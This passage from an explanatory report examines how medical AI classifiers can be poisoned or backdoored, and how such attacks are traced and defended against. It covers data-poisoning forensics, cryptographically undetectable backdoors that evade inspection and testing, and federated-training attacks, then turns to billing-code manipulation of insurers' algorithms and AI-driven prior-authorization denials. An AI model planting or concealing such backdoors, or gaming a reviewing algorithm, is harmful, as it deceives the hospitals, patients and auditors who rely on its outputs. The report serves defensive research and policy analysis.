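where the loss *ℓ* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *y*. With BadNets on small photographs, the average loss was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the wrong answer. After the copy forgot an innocent cluster, the loss was 0.02, or 98%. After it forgot a poisoned cluster, the loss was 6.91, or 0.1%. The gap is so wide that the software can hardly confuse the two.

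The researchers tried six attacks, with 1,000 wrong answers for each combination of attack and data. The poisoned examples had wrong labels in the first three attacks, while in the rest the attacker altered the examples themselves and the labels were correct. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method found.

| Attack | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
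|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a pattern added to photographs | 99.1–99.5% | 98.9–99.1% | 11–143 |
| Trojan, an optimised pattern on faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real glasses worn as a trigger | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, nearly invisible changes | 98.4–99.3% | 96.8–97.4% | 19–202 |
| Witches' Brew, nearly invisible changes | 99.1–99.7% | 96.8–97.9% | 21–194 |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

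At these rates, for BadNets on the smaller collection, the method found about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. If one supplier had contributed nearly all of the flagged images, that pattern would still be visible despite the 25 scattered errors.

The glasses are the most relevant test for a clinic, because a person can wear or hold a trigger in front of a camera. Two established defences that the researchers adapted for tracing did badly on this attack. One reached 43% precision and the other found no trigger. The new method missed 2.9% of the poisoned photographs, but these contributed little to the attack. Leaving them out of the training data lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs.

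### Attackers who expect to be traced

Shan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the tracing worked. The attacker tried disguising poisoned examples as innocent ones, adding harmless examples to fill the gap between the clusters, splitting the poison into two groups and combining two backdoors. In the detailed results for these tricks, precision never fell below 94.1%. When precision was at that minimum, the attack worked only 21% of the time, because poisoned examples that the tracing software can't easily distinguish from innocent ones also affect the model less.

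An investigator needs to know whether poisoning caused the error. Ordinary mistakes and errors caused by adversarial noise depend on the whole model, so making the model forget either cluster usually affects the wrong answer. If the software can set aside neither cluster in the first round, it reports that poisoning was not the cause. The researchers tested this with four kinds of adversarial noise and with ordinary mistakes on all five datasets, and the software never wrongly identified poisoning as the cause. That would be valuable in a hospital, where nearly every wrong answer is an ordinary mistake.

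More worryingly, an attacker might design an input to make the tracing software implicate an innocent supplier. The researchers did not test this. They advise having a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

Tracing also depends on records held by different organisations. The hospital must have kept the exact image that the classifier received. The vendor must have kept that version of the model, the training software and settings, and every training example. Someone must also have recorded where each example came from, in a record that no insider could edit. Without that record, the investigator would know which 250 X-rays caused the harm but not who supplied them.

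The method assumes the attacker controlled at most half of the training data and had no access to the rest of the training process. It would not catch a vendor who edited the model's parameters directly, and a vendor who deliberately poisoned the training data would be unlikely to hand that data over.

None of the tests used medical data. X-rays resemble one another more than photographs do, and labelers disagree about them more often, so clean and poisoned examples may be harder to separate. The wrong-label attacks also usually poisoned 10% of the data. Finding 250 poisoned images among a million is harder than finding 5,000 among 50,000, and a developer would need to test the method on that harder task before relying on it in a hospital.

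### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Tracing starts after the backdoor has done harm. A hospital would prefer to find it before buying the model, but any examination is limited in what it can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company builds in a backdoor and later sells applicants a service that changes a few unimportant digits in their forms so that the bank approves the loan. A dishonest vendor that trained an insurer's classifier could sell clinics the same service.

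The bank could test the classifier by sending it inputs and checking its answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that such testing can't reveal a well-made backdoor in any type of model. Their backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, so a tester without the secret key can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, as does most of modern cryptography.

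The bank could also inspect the model by reading all of its parameters. This may expose the first backdoor, because the network contains a part that checks signatures. For two simple types of network, the researchers built a backdoor that inspection does not reveal, even to someone who also has the training data. Both types have a single hidden layer that starts from random numbers. The dishonest company uses the right data and training procedure, but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern.

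The proof shows that, for one type of network, any program that could reliably tell the tampered random numbers from untampered ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on them. For the other type, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a small group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so the proof doesn't rule out detection by a slower search, such as one that takes longer than the age of the universe.

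Training a model to be robust does not rule out this kind of backdoor. Suppose a training method, used honestly, always produces a perfectly robust classifier. If a dishonest vendor can plant the backdoor while using that method, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from the robust one, yet the vendor can change its answer on any input by altering the input slightly. No efficient test can therefore certify that such a model is robust just by examining it, because the test would have to pass the honest version and fail the backdoored one.

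### What the proof leaves open

Backdoors that inspection cannot detect have been proven to exist only in networks much simpler than the ones hospitals use. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) put a related backdoor into image classifiers of two modern kinds, including some for biomedical images. Five defences failed to remove it without ruining the model, but the paper only conjectures that the backdoor is undetectable.

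In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger result for a class of deeper networks. Their honest and corrupted models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester tell them apart. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, so it does not cover an ordinary ResNet-50 either. This backdoor instead lets the vendor change an image a great deal while the model's output stays almost the same, which could hide a disease that the change should have revealed.

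Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone without the secret key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. A vendor's customers may hardly need a backdoor if the classifier has no protection, like the three that Finlayson and colleagues fooled. A backdoor is more valuable when the model is otherwise robust.

Using a backdoor can also expose it. In the 2022 backdoors that survive inspection, the key is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the input. If a hospital has both the original X-ray in the PACS and the altered copy that the classifier received, it can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then search its stored images for it. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because seeing one signed input doesn't help anyone sign another.

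An insider who can only add poisoned examples has less power than a vendor who controls the training. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. If the model learned to recognise the trigger from this data, a second model can learn it the same way, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can also work out the trigger. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

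This method reconstructs a trigger rather than detecting that one exists, and it needs far more labelled examples than a hospital with a single suspicious X-ray would have. But *Poison Forensics* recovers almost all of the poisoned training examples in its tests, so a vendor could first use it to find the poisoned examples, then use the reconstruction method to learn what else would set off the backdoor.

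### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without checking them for germs, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir. The approach comes from 1980s research on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds numbers, keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 62. The user asks for 17 + 62, which gives 79, and for 25 − 62, which wraps around from −37 to 63. Adding 79 and 63 gives 142, and the last two digits are the correct sum, 42. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. Rigging the program to get 17 + 25 wrong would rarely affect the result,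 because the user almost never asks that question.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work on machine-learning models if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. One version covers answers that are close to a linear function of the inputs, as in a risk score that adds up weighted laboratory values. To get a safe score for a particular patient, the software does the following:

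1. Choose two random sets of laboratory values that lie on a straight line with the patient's own.
2. Ask the model to score both.
3. Extend the line through those two scores to the patient's values.
4. Repeat with new random sets and take the median.

The model never has to score the patient directly, so a false score planted for this patient has almost no effect. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but the user has to check that the model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, which takes only a modest number of test cases.

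Extending the line magnifies errors. In the basic version of the proof, the acceptable error must exceed the model's typical error by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs. For ten laboratory values the factor is 200, which is demanding. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels it is about three million. The proof also doesn't fit medical data, because no diagnosis is a linear function of pixel values and real patients' results are not spread evenly over a known region, as the proof assumes. Other versions handle polynomials and some short decision trees, but nothing nearly as complex as a chest X-ray classifier.

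The averaging behind randomised smoothing only partly protects an image classifier, because a vendor can corrupt the answers for every image near a chosen one. Further training by the hospital doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a vendor can rebuild any network, at a modest increase in size, so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged, though a hospital might notice that its training had no effect.

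### Signing the data and recording the training

Since inspecting the finished model may reveal nothing, a buyer has good reason to ask for evidence of how the vendor made it. The easiest step is for the vendor to sign the model file, so that the hospital can check that the model is unaltered each time the software starts. This check catches an intruder swapping the file on the hospital's server, but a model that the vendor corrupted before signing would still pass.

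Signing the training data extends the protection further back. Each hospital that contributes an X-ray could sign the image together with its label, and the vendor could keep the signatures in a tamper-evident record. Changing a label at the vendor's office would then leave a mismatch with the signature. An insider at the contributing hospital could still sign a false label, but the signature would show which hospital it came from, and the method in *Poison Forensics* needs that information to trace an example to its source.

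Reviewing training data by hand is not an adequate defense against poisoning. At one minute per image, a million X-rays would take one person about ten years of full-time work. The reviewer would find wrong labels and visible oddities but would miss attacks that use correct labels and nearly invisible changes.

A vendor could also record the hash of the data, the software, the settings, the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that an auditor could repeat the run and check that it produces the same model. Repeating the run is affordable for an ordinary image classifier but not for a very large pretrained model. The vendor would also have to set up the software so that two runs give identical results, which graphics cards don't guarantee by default.

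The 2022 proof shows that a dishonest vendor could supply a perfect record, with approved data and software, and still hide a backdoor in the random starting values. An auditor who reran the training would reproduce the corrupted model exactly. The vendor must therefore not choose these values alone.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest letting the customer supply the random values used in training, or having several parties generate them together. For example, the vendor picks a secret number and sends the hospital its hash. The hospital replies with its own number. The vendor then reveals the secret number, the hospital checks it against the hash, and a standard procedure expands the sum of the two numbers into all the random values needed. If the secret number is long enough that nobody can guess it from the hash, neither side can steer the result.

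In principle, the vendor could instead give the hospital a cryptographic proof that it carried out the training correctly, so that nobody has to repeat it. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof is also suitable only when the vendor supplies computing power for a procedure the hospital has chosen. Most hospitals buy expertise as well, and a vendor that chooses the data and designs the procedure can influence the model through those choices, even if it then carries out the training correctly.

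The most reliable way to remove a backdoor is to discard the model and train a new one with trusted data, software and random numbers. This doesn't require knowing anything about the backdoor. But developers often start from a network that somebody else has trained, as Finlayson and colleagues did, and a backdoor in that network can survive further training. For the same reason, Abtahi and colleagues warn that a model built in the hospital is not automatically safer than one from a vendor. The hospital's own staff can also poison the data, and its security team is probably smaller than the vendor's.

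To be able to retrain after an attack, a hospital group should keep an older starting network and a set of training data from before the suspected tampering, and have an outsider hold their hashes. The retrained model may be less accurate because it learns from less data. Until it is ready, radiologists can read the X-rays without a score.

### When hospitals don't share their records

Defending against poisoned data is harder in federated training, in which hospitals train a model together without sharing patients' records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own X-rays and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server. The server combines the changes, sends back the updated model, and repeats the process. This protects patients' privacy, but no one can examine all the training data, so the coordinator can't use the method described in *Poison Forensics*.

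The usual defence is for the server to ignore or limit contributions that differ too much from the rest. Abtahi and colleagues recommend this as the main protection for federated training, but in the same paper they call it inadequate against sophisticated attackers, who can keep their changes within the normal range. It can also penalise honest hospitals, such as a children's hospital that sends unusual changes because its patients have smaller chests and different diseases.

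In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that existing defences often had little effect when the participants' data differed widely or many participants were malicious. They developed FLForensics, which they describe as the first method for tracing poison in federated training. Like *Poison Forensics*, it begins with an input that the finished model got wrong, but it traces the error to participants instead of individual training examples. Jia and colleagues proved that it can separate honest from malicious participants under a formal definition of poisoning. In tests on five benchmark datasets, it traced both existing attacks and attacks designed to evade it.

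A coordinator that wants to trace attacks has to keep a record of what each hospital contributed. For a network the size of ResNet-50, one hospital's parameter changes from one round of training take up about 100 MB. Storing them all for 50 hospitals and 200 rounds would take about 1 TB, which is cheap. Privacy is the bigger obstacle. Parameter changes can reveal information about the patients whose data produced them, so some federated systems encrypt the changes so that the server can recover only their total. The server then can't tell one hospital's contribution from another's.

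Even when tracing works, it identifies only the hospital, not the person responsible. The hospital may be a victim too, for instance of a technician who altered 250 labels or an intruder who took over the training computer. Only the hospital has the records needed to find out who did it, and it may be reluctant to look. The agreement between the hospitals could require each one to keep its training data for a fixed period and let an independent examiner search it on site, so no patient records have to leave the building.

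## Billing codes chosen to satisfy an insurer's algorithm

A clinic's billing office can influence an insurer's software by choosing which true statements to include in a genuine claim sent from its own account. Unlike the attacks described so far, this doesn't require anyone to alter a file, stage a scene or corrupt a model.

In *Science* in 2019, Finlayson and colleagues gave an example involving metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions, such as high blood pressure and high cholesterol, that often occur together. The website of the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing for the separate conditions instead. A doctor who follows this advice omits a true diagnosis without adding a false one.

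### How claims get their codes

Billing staff turn a doctor's notes into codes, and several codes may fit the same facts. The insurer's software then makes a first decision to approve or refuse the claim. Doctors told Finlayson that they got no useful explanation of refusals, so their staff largely learned by trial and error which combinations of codes worked. In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, he wrote that hospitals spent up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and that some were already investing in software to optimise billing.

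Upcoding is cruder, because the provider bills for a more expensive service than it provided. Some doctors, for example, exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted.

Insurers can upcode too. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers to run Medicare Advantage plans. It pays more for sicker members, so a plan gains by reporting more diagnoses. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes federal audits of two plans that had frequently exaggerated their members' health needs. The overpayments came to almost $180 million over two years.

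### One patient, three truthful claims

Suppose a clinic claims $200 for a patient whose record supports six diagnoses: obesity, heart disease, metabolic syndrome, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high triglycerides (a type of blood fat). The first and last rows of the table follow the example in *Science*, where the insurer refused the first claim and approved the last. The percentages and the middle row are invented.

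| Diagnoses on the claim | Chance of approval | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, heart disease, metabolic syndrome | 20% | $40 |
| All six | 35% | $70 |
| All except metabolic syndrome | 90% | $180 |

If *T* is the set of codes that the record supports, the clinic is looking for the selection *S* from *T* that maximises

*a*(*S*) × *v*(*S*),

where *a* is the chance of approval and *v* is the payment. Six codes allow 63 selections, and 20 codes allow more than a million. Billing staff can try only a few of them, but software could learn from thousands of past decisions.

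Finlayson and colleagues treated this as adversarial behaviour because the clinic chooses its input to make a model give a particular answer, even if it found that input by guessing. The earliest formal work on adversarial behaviour, from 2004, was about spammers who evaded filters, for instance by adding innocent words to their messages. Finlayson admitted that the billing-code attack was technically "a fairly boring" one, but he used it as evidence that people in healthcare already had reasons to manipulate algorithms.

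### Why the earlier defences don't help

The claim's hash matches because nobody has changed the file since the clinic wrote it. A signature proves the clinic sent the claim, which helps if the insurer later wants its money back, but it doesn't show why the clinic left out a code.

Certifying a model against small changes doesn't work either. Software can represent a claim as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each code present. Replacing metabolic syndrome with three other conditions changes four entries, so the change has length √4, or 2. Adding a cancer diagnosis changes only one entry, so it has length 1. A model certified to give the same output after any change of length 2 or less would also give the same output when a cancer diagnosis is added.

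A query history could help a little. If a clinic submits the same visit three times with different codes, the insurer can see the pattern. But a clinic can avoid this pattern by learning from refused claims for different patients instead of resubmitting the same visit.

### Comparing claims with medical records

Auditors can ask for the patient's medical record and check whether it supports each code. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, does this every year for a sample of payments. The table shows the improper payment estimates from CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026). Medicaid is the public programme for people with low incomes.

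| Programme | Share of spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | 6.55% | $28.83 billion |
| Medicare Advantage | 6.09% | $23.67 billion |
| Medicare drug plans | 4.00% | $4.23 billion |
| Medicaid | 6.12% | $37.39 billion |

CMS warns that these figures do not measure fraud. For example, insufficient paperwork accounted for 77% of the Medicaid amount. The Medicare Advantage figure is closer to a measure of upcoding. According to CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM)*, plans received $21.43 billion too much, and missing or insufficient documents accounted for only $0.87 billion of that. Most of the rest came from diagnoses that the records did not support.

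Some of those will have been honest mistakes, but honest mistakes should also cause plans to miss diagnoses and lose money. Until the 2021 fiscal year, CMS counted diagnoses that its reviewers found but the plan had not reported. That year, overpayments were 6.73% of spending and underpayments 3.55%, so plans gained nearly twice as much from errors as they lost.

The clinic that left out metabolic syndrome would pass this kind of audit, since its record supports every code it submitted. The audit also relies on the record being accurate, and the provider writes the record.

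### Looking for unusual patterns

An auditor can also compare a clinic with similar ones. Suppose other clinics report metabolic syndrome in 30% of patients with these conditions, and one clinic reports it in none of 400 such patients. The auditor would expect about 120 cases, so chance can't explain the difference. But the clinic may be following the Endocrine Society's advice, and if most clinics follow it, a clinic that reports the diagnosis will be the one that stands out.

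Statistical methods are therefore better for choosing which records to read than for proving fraud. CMS already uses predictive models this way. In its audits of 2020 payments to Medicare Advantage plans, it selects from the quarter of members whose diagnoses seem least likely to be confirmed by a review, according to Mondaq. It then reads the records of 35 to 200 members per contract.

The models can find only the kinds of fraud that somebody thought to look for. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Medicare* that CMS had failed to identify or assess some known fraud risks in traditional Medicare. For instance, suppliers of medical equipment might be able to get around the checks on new suppliers.

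### How long audits take and how much they recover

Claims audits are the largest working example in this field of identifying problems after the fact, but they are slow. CMS began auditing payments from 2018 to Medicare Advantage plans in November 2024, according to Mintz (2025). In early 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that the agency still expected to recover money from its audits for 2011 to 2013 "soon".

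The amount recovered depends on whether auditors may extrapolate. Suppose they choose 100 members from a group of 5,000 and find an average overpayment of $400. The plan returns $40,000 if it repays only what they found, but $2 million if they apply the average to the whole group. Without extrapolation, the plan keeps 98% of the excess, so cheating is profitable even when the auditors make no mistakes.

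CMS adopted a rule in 2023 that allowed extrapolation, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in September 2025. According to Crowell & Moring, this was because the agency had changed its reasons for dropping an adjustment that favoured the plans without giving them a chance to comment. The government appealed. In November 2026 CMS proposed new audit rules that it thinks could bring in about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Even the full amount would be only about 42% of the latest estimate of annual overpayments. The wider proposal would also make plans report providers they suspect of fraud, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026).

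There is no official figure for the share of fraudulent payments the government recovers, because nobody knows the total amount of fraud. Miller (2026), in *Healthcare fraud recoveries top $5.5 billion despite enforcement slowdown*, gives the recoveries in a July federal report. If they cover six months, a year's recoveries at the same rate would equal about 12% of the $94 billion in improper payments in the table. This comparison is rough because many improper payments are not fraud and the recovered money may have been paid out in earlier years.

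Repayment alone is a weak deterrent, because a provider that gets caught ends up roughly where it would have been if it had billed honestly. Under the False Claims Act, however, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim can owe three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. The government can also exclude offenders from its programmes. It excluded more than 1,200 people and organisations between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *HHS watchdog says it's targeting Medicaid, Medicare Advantage fraud* (Halleman, 2026). But these penalties hardly threaten a clinic that submits only true codes.

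### AI that reviews requests

Recent figures on how many providers use AI to choose codes or write appeals are hard to find. Providers have a clear incentive to do so, since a language model can read a long record and suggest every code the record supports, or draft an appeal in seconds. More is known about payers. Medicare Advantage plans already use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and patients' advocates complain that some decisions come from software alone, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

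Traditional Medicare rarely required such approval until January 2026, when CMS started a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies review the requests, and CMS encouraged them to use AI. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that each company runs its own undisclosed algorithm.

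Checking a request before treatment avoids having to recover the money years later. But the companies that do the checking earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, which gives them an incentive to deny requests (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). CMS limits this incentive by requiring a clinician to review every denial and by withholding the company's payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. Even so, in March CMS told the company in Washington State that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the rules.

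In the first six months of Medicare's prior-authorization pilot, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than researchers expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that the researchers could not yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

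The evidence of delay is clearer. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take one to three days were taking 15 to 20 in April, according to Senator Cantwell's office, and almost 100 patients were waiting for injections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the government's records and published about 1,000 pages. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, writes that the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients.

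### When the algorithm is wrong

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that the *Science* article had taken the insurer's side. A workaround changes the input so that a model that would have been wrong gives the right answer, which is the opposite of what an adversarial example does. Slee noted that the two look identical when nobody can establish the right answer, as with many borderline diagnoses. Whether leaving out metabolic syndrome is an attack or a workaround depends on whether the insurer had a good reason to refuse the claim.

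Workarounds are common wherever software makes decisions about people. Slee cites a study of welfare caseworkers in Ontario who learned to enter clients' details so that the system's decisions matched their own view of what the law allowed. He feared that hashing and similar controls would reduce doctors to supervised data-entry clerks, unable to resist when insurers tighten their rules. Finlayson and colleagues had recognised part of the problem, imagining a doctor who adds particular phrases to a record so that a patient who badly needs an opioid will pass an insurer's risk model.

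The pilot in Texas gives Slee's argument some support. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there were approved on first submission, and 84% after a physician's review. So more than half of the requests that failed at first were later approved. Some may only have lacked a document, but a doctor who sees this repeatedly will be tempted to write whatever will be approved the first time.

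The argument is much weaker as a defence of the unsupported diagnoses in Medicare Advantage. Reporting an illness that the record doesn't support brings the plan more money, usually without getting the patient any treatment, and taxpayers cover the cost. A false diagnosis may also mislead the next doctor who reads it. Even a well-meant workaround that helps one patient harms others by hiding the evidence that the rule is wrong. An appeal takes longer but puts the mistake on record.

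Slee's objection therefore counts more against checks before treatment than against audits after payment. When CMS audits a plan's diagnoses, the government and an insurer are disputing money, and the patient has usually already been treated. Audits of individual treatments need more care, since a late refusal can leave the patient with the bill. Auditors could also use their data to look for bad rules. If hundreds of clinics leave out the same true diagnosis, the insurer should find out why it refuses those claims before it accuses anyone of fraud.

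## Security and logging duties in European and US law

Anyone investigating a suspected attack on a classifier depends on which records they can demand and whether the vendor or hospital has kept them, much as Medicare's auditors depend on the patient's medical record to check a claim. In the European Union, the main sources of security and logging duties are the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. In the United States, they include section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers the cybersecurity of medical devices, and HIPAA, the federal law on health information. Regulators in both places also publish non-binding guidance on how they interpret the law.

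### Logs and robustness in the AI Act

The AI Act sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI products that are medical devices, if device law requires an independent body to assess them before sale. Most classifiers that analyze scans will probably qualify.

*Article 12*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, states that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and monitor how the system is working. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the article also gives a minimum list of what to log, which includes the time of each use, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it. There is no such list for medical devices, so a vendor could log that the classifier ran at 14:02 and argue that this was enough,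 although the log wouldn't show which image it received.

Vendors must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must hospitals (European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a patient whose cancer was found after two years could argue that six months was too short for a screening product. The vendor might reply that data-protection law limits how long it can keep health data, since both articles let other laws set a different period. Neither article requires a tamper-evident log or a copy held by an outsider, so a clinic that cheats may be the only one holding the evidence against it.

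The European Commission's *Article 15* is unusually specific about attacks. It names data poisoning, adversarial examples and model poisoning (tampering with the pretrained parts of a model), and requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them, but only "where appropriate". It sets no minimum accuracy under attack and no certified radius, and it leaves the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks. One vendor might comply by using adversarial training or an input detector, while another might argue that neither is appropriate because its only users would be radiologists with no reason to cheat.

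Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses. This describes an intruder on the hospital network, but not an ophthalmologist who attaches an adversarial patch to the lens of the clinic's own camera. The article's passage on adversarial examples doesn't specify who makes them, so it may still cover the ophthalmologist. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say earlier research had largely neglected.

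### Duties that start in 2028

None of these four articles binds the makers or users of diagnostic devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, applies them to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Older products get a longer exemption. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A classifier that first goes on sale in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2035 without a log that meets Article 12. The exemption also covers the hospitals that use the model. It gives vendors a reason not to redesign an old model, even if a redesign would make it harder to fool. For systems intended for public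 authorities, vendors and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the exemption would otherwise apply. This deadline will affect public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

The Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the overlapping duties in the AI Act can be limited. This power covers Articles 12, 15 and 19 but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to keep whatever logs they control.

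### One assessment under two laws

The body that assesses a device under the device regulation also checks the AI Act's requirements on logs and robustness in the same procedure, so a vendor doesn't need separate approvals under the two laws. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is official guidance on how the two laws interact, and the Commission must publish further guidelines by August 2027.

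This arrangement may not last. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued in December 2025, would revise the device rules and change the AI Act's list of product laws. TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that medical devices could fall outside the AI Act as a result.

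The July amendments already made a similar change for machinery, moving it to a part of the list where only a few of the Act's provisions apply, none of them about logging, robustness or incident reports. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so the protection is supposed to continue under those rules. Whether medical devices would keep the same protection after such a move would depend on the revised device rules. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, but the reform has not yet become law.

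### What counts as an incident

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, vendors must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. They must then investigate, and they may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until they have told the authorities. This restriction would be valuable after a suspected backdoor attack, because a vendor that overwrote the old model while testing a new one could destroy the evidence.

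For medical devices, however, Article 73 of the AI Act limits reports to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A missed collapsed lung would be reported through the device regulation's system instead. Poisoning a model to miss pneumonia in one demographic group might still require a report under Article 73, since that could be unlawful discrimination. The ban on altering the AI system applies after an Article 73 report, so in an ordinary injury case an investigator would probably have to rely on device law to preserve the model.

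Device law doesn't fit every attack either. The device regulation's definition of an incident, quoted in the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73, begins with "any malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device". A classifier that gives a wrong answer because of adversarial noise has arguably malfunctioned. But if an intruder replaces a patient's scan with a healthy person's, the classifier correctly finds nothing, and the fault lies in the network or the PACS.

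Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that, under the draft, an indirect link between an AI system and harm is enough for the system to count as the cause, and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. The draft also interprets a hospital's duty to inform the vendor "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). That duty is in Article 26, which has no exception for medical devices, so a hospital may have to alert the vendor even when the vendor does not have to report the incident under Article 73. If the hospital has reason to think the system is a risk to patients, it must also stop using the system and inform the authorities.

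The July amendments didn't postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify medical devices as high-risk don't apply until August 2028. Until then, Article 73 probably has no effect on these devices.

### American duties for device makers

Congress enacted section 524B in December 2022 (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). It covers "cyber devices", broadly those with software that can connect to the internet. A company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise one must have a plan for dealing with security weaknesses that emerge after sale. It must also provide patches and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. Finally, it must supply a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones.

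Like the AI Act, section 524B does not cover many older products. It applies when a company submits an application, so a classifier that FDA authorised before the section took effect is exempt until the company makes a change that needs a new submission. The software component list can show that a product contains a library with a known flaw. But it does not include training images, so it would not help anyone trace 250 poisoned X-rays.

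The section binds manufacturers, not hospitals. Morgan Lewis discusses it in connection with the False Claims Act. A manufacturer that misstates its product's security may therefore risk liability under that Act as well as a refused application.

### FDA's recommendations

In February 2026, FDA issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, replacing a version from June 2025. It repeats the binding duties in section 524B and adds recommendations on how to meet them. Companies may choose another approach that satisfies the law, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* notes that the guidance doesn't mandate specific technical measures.

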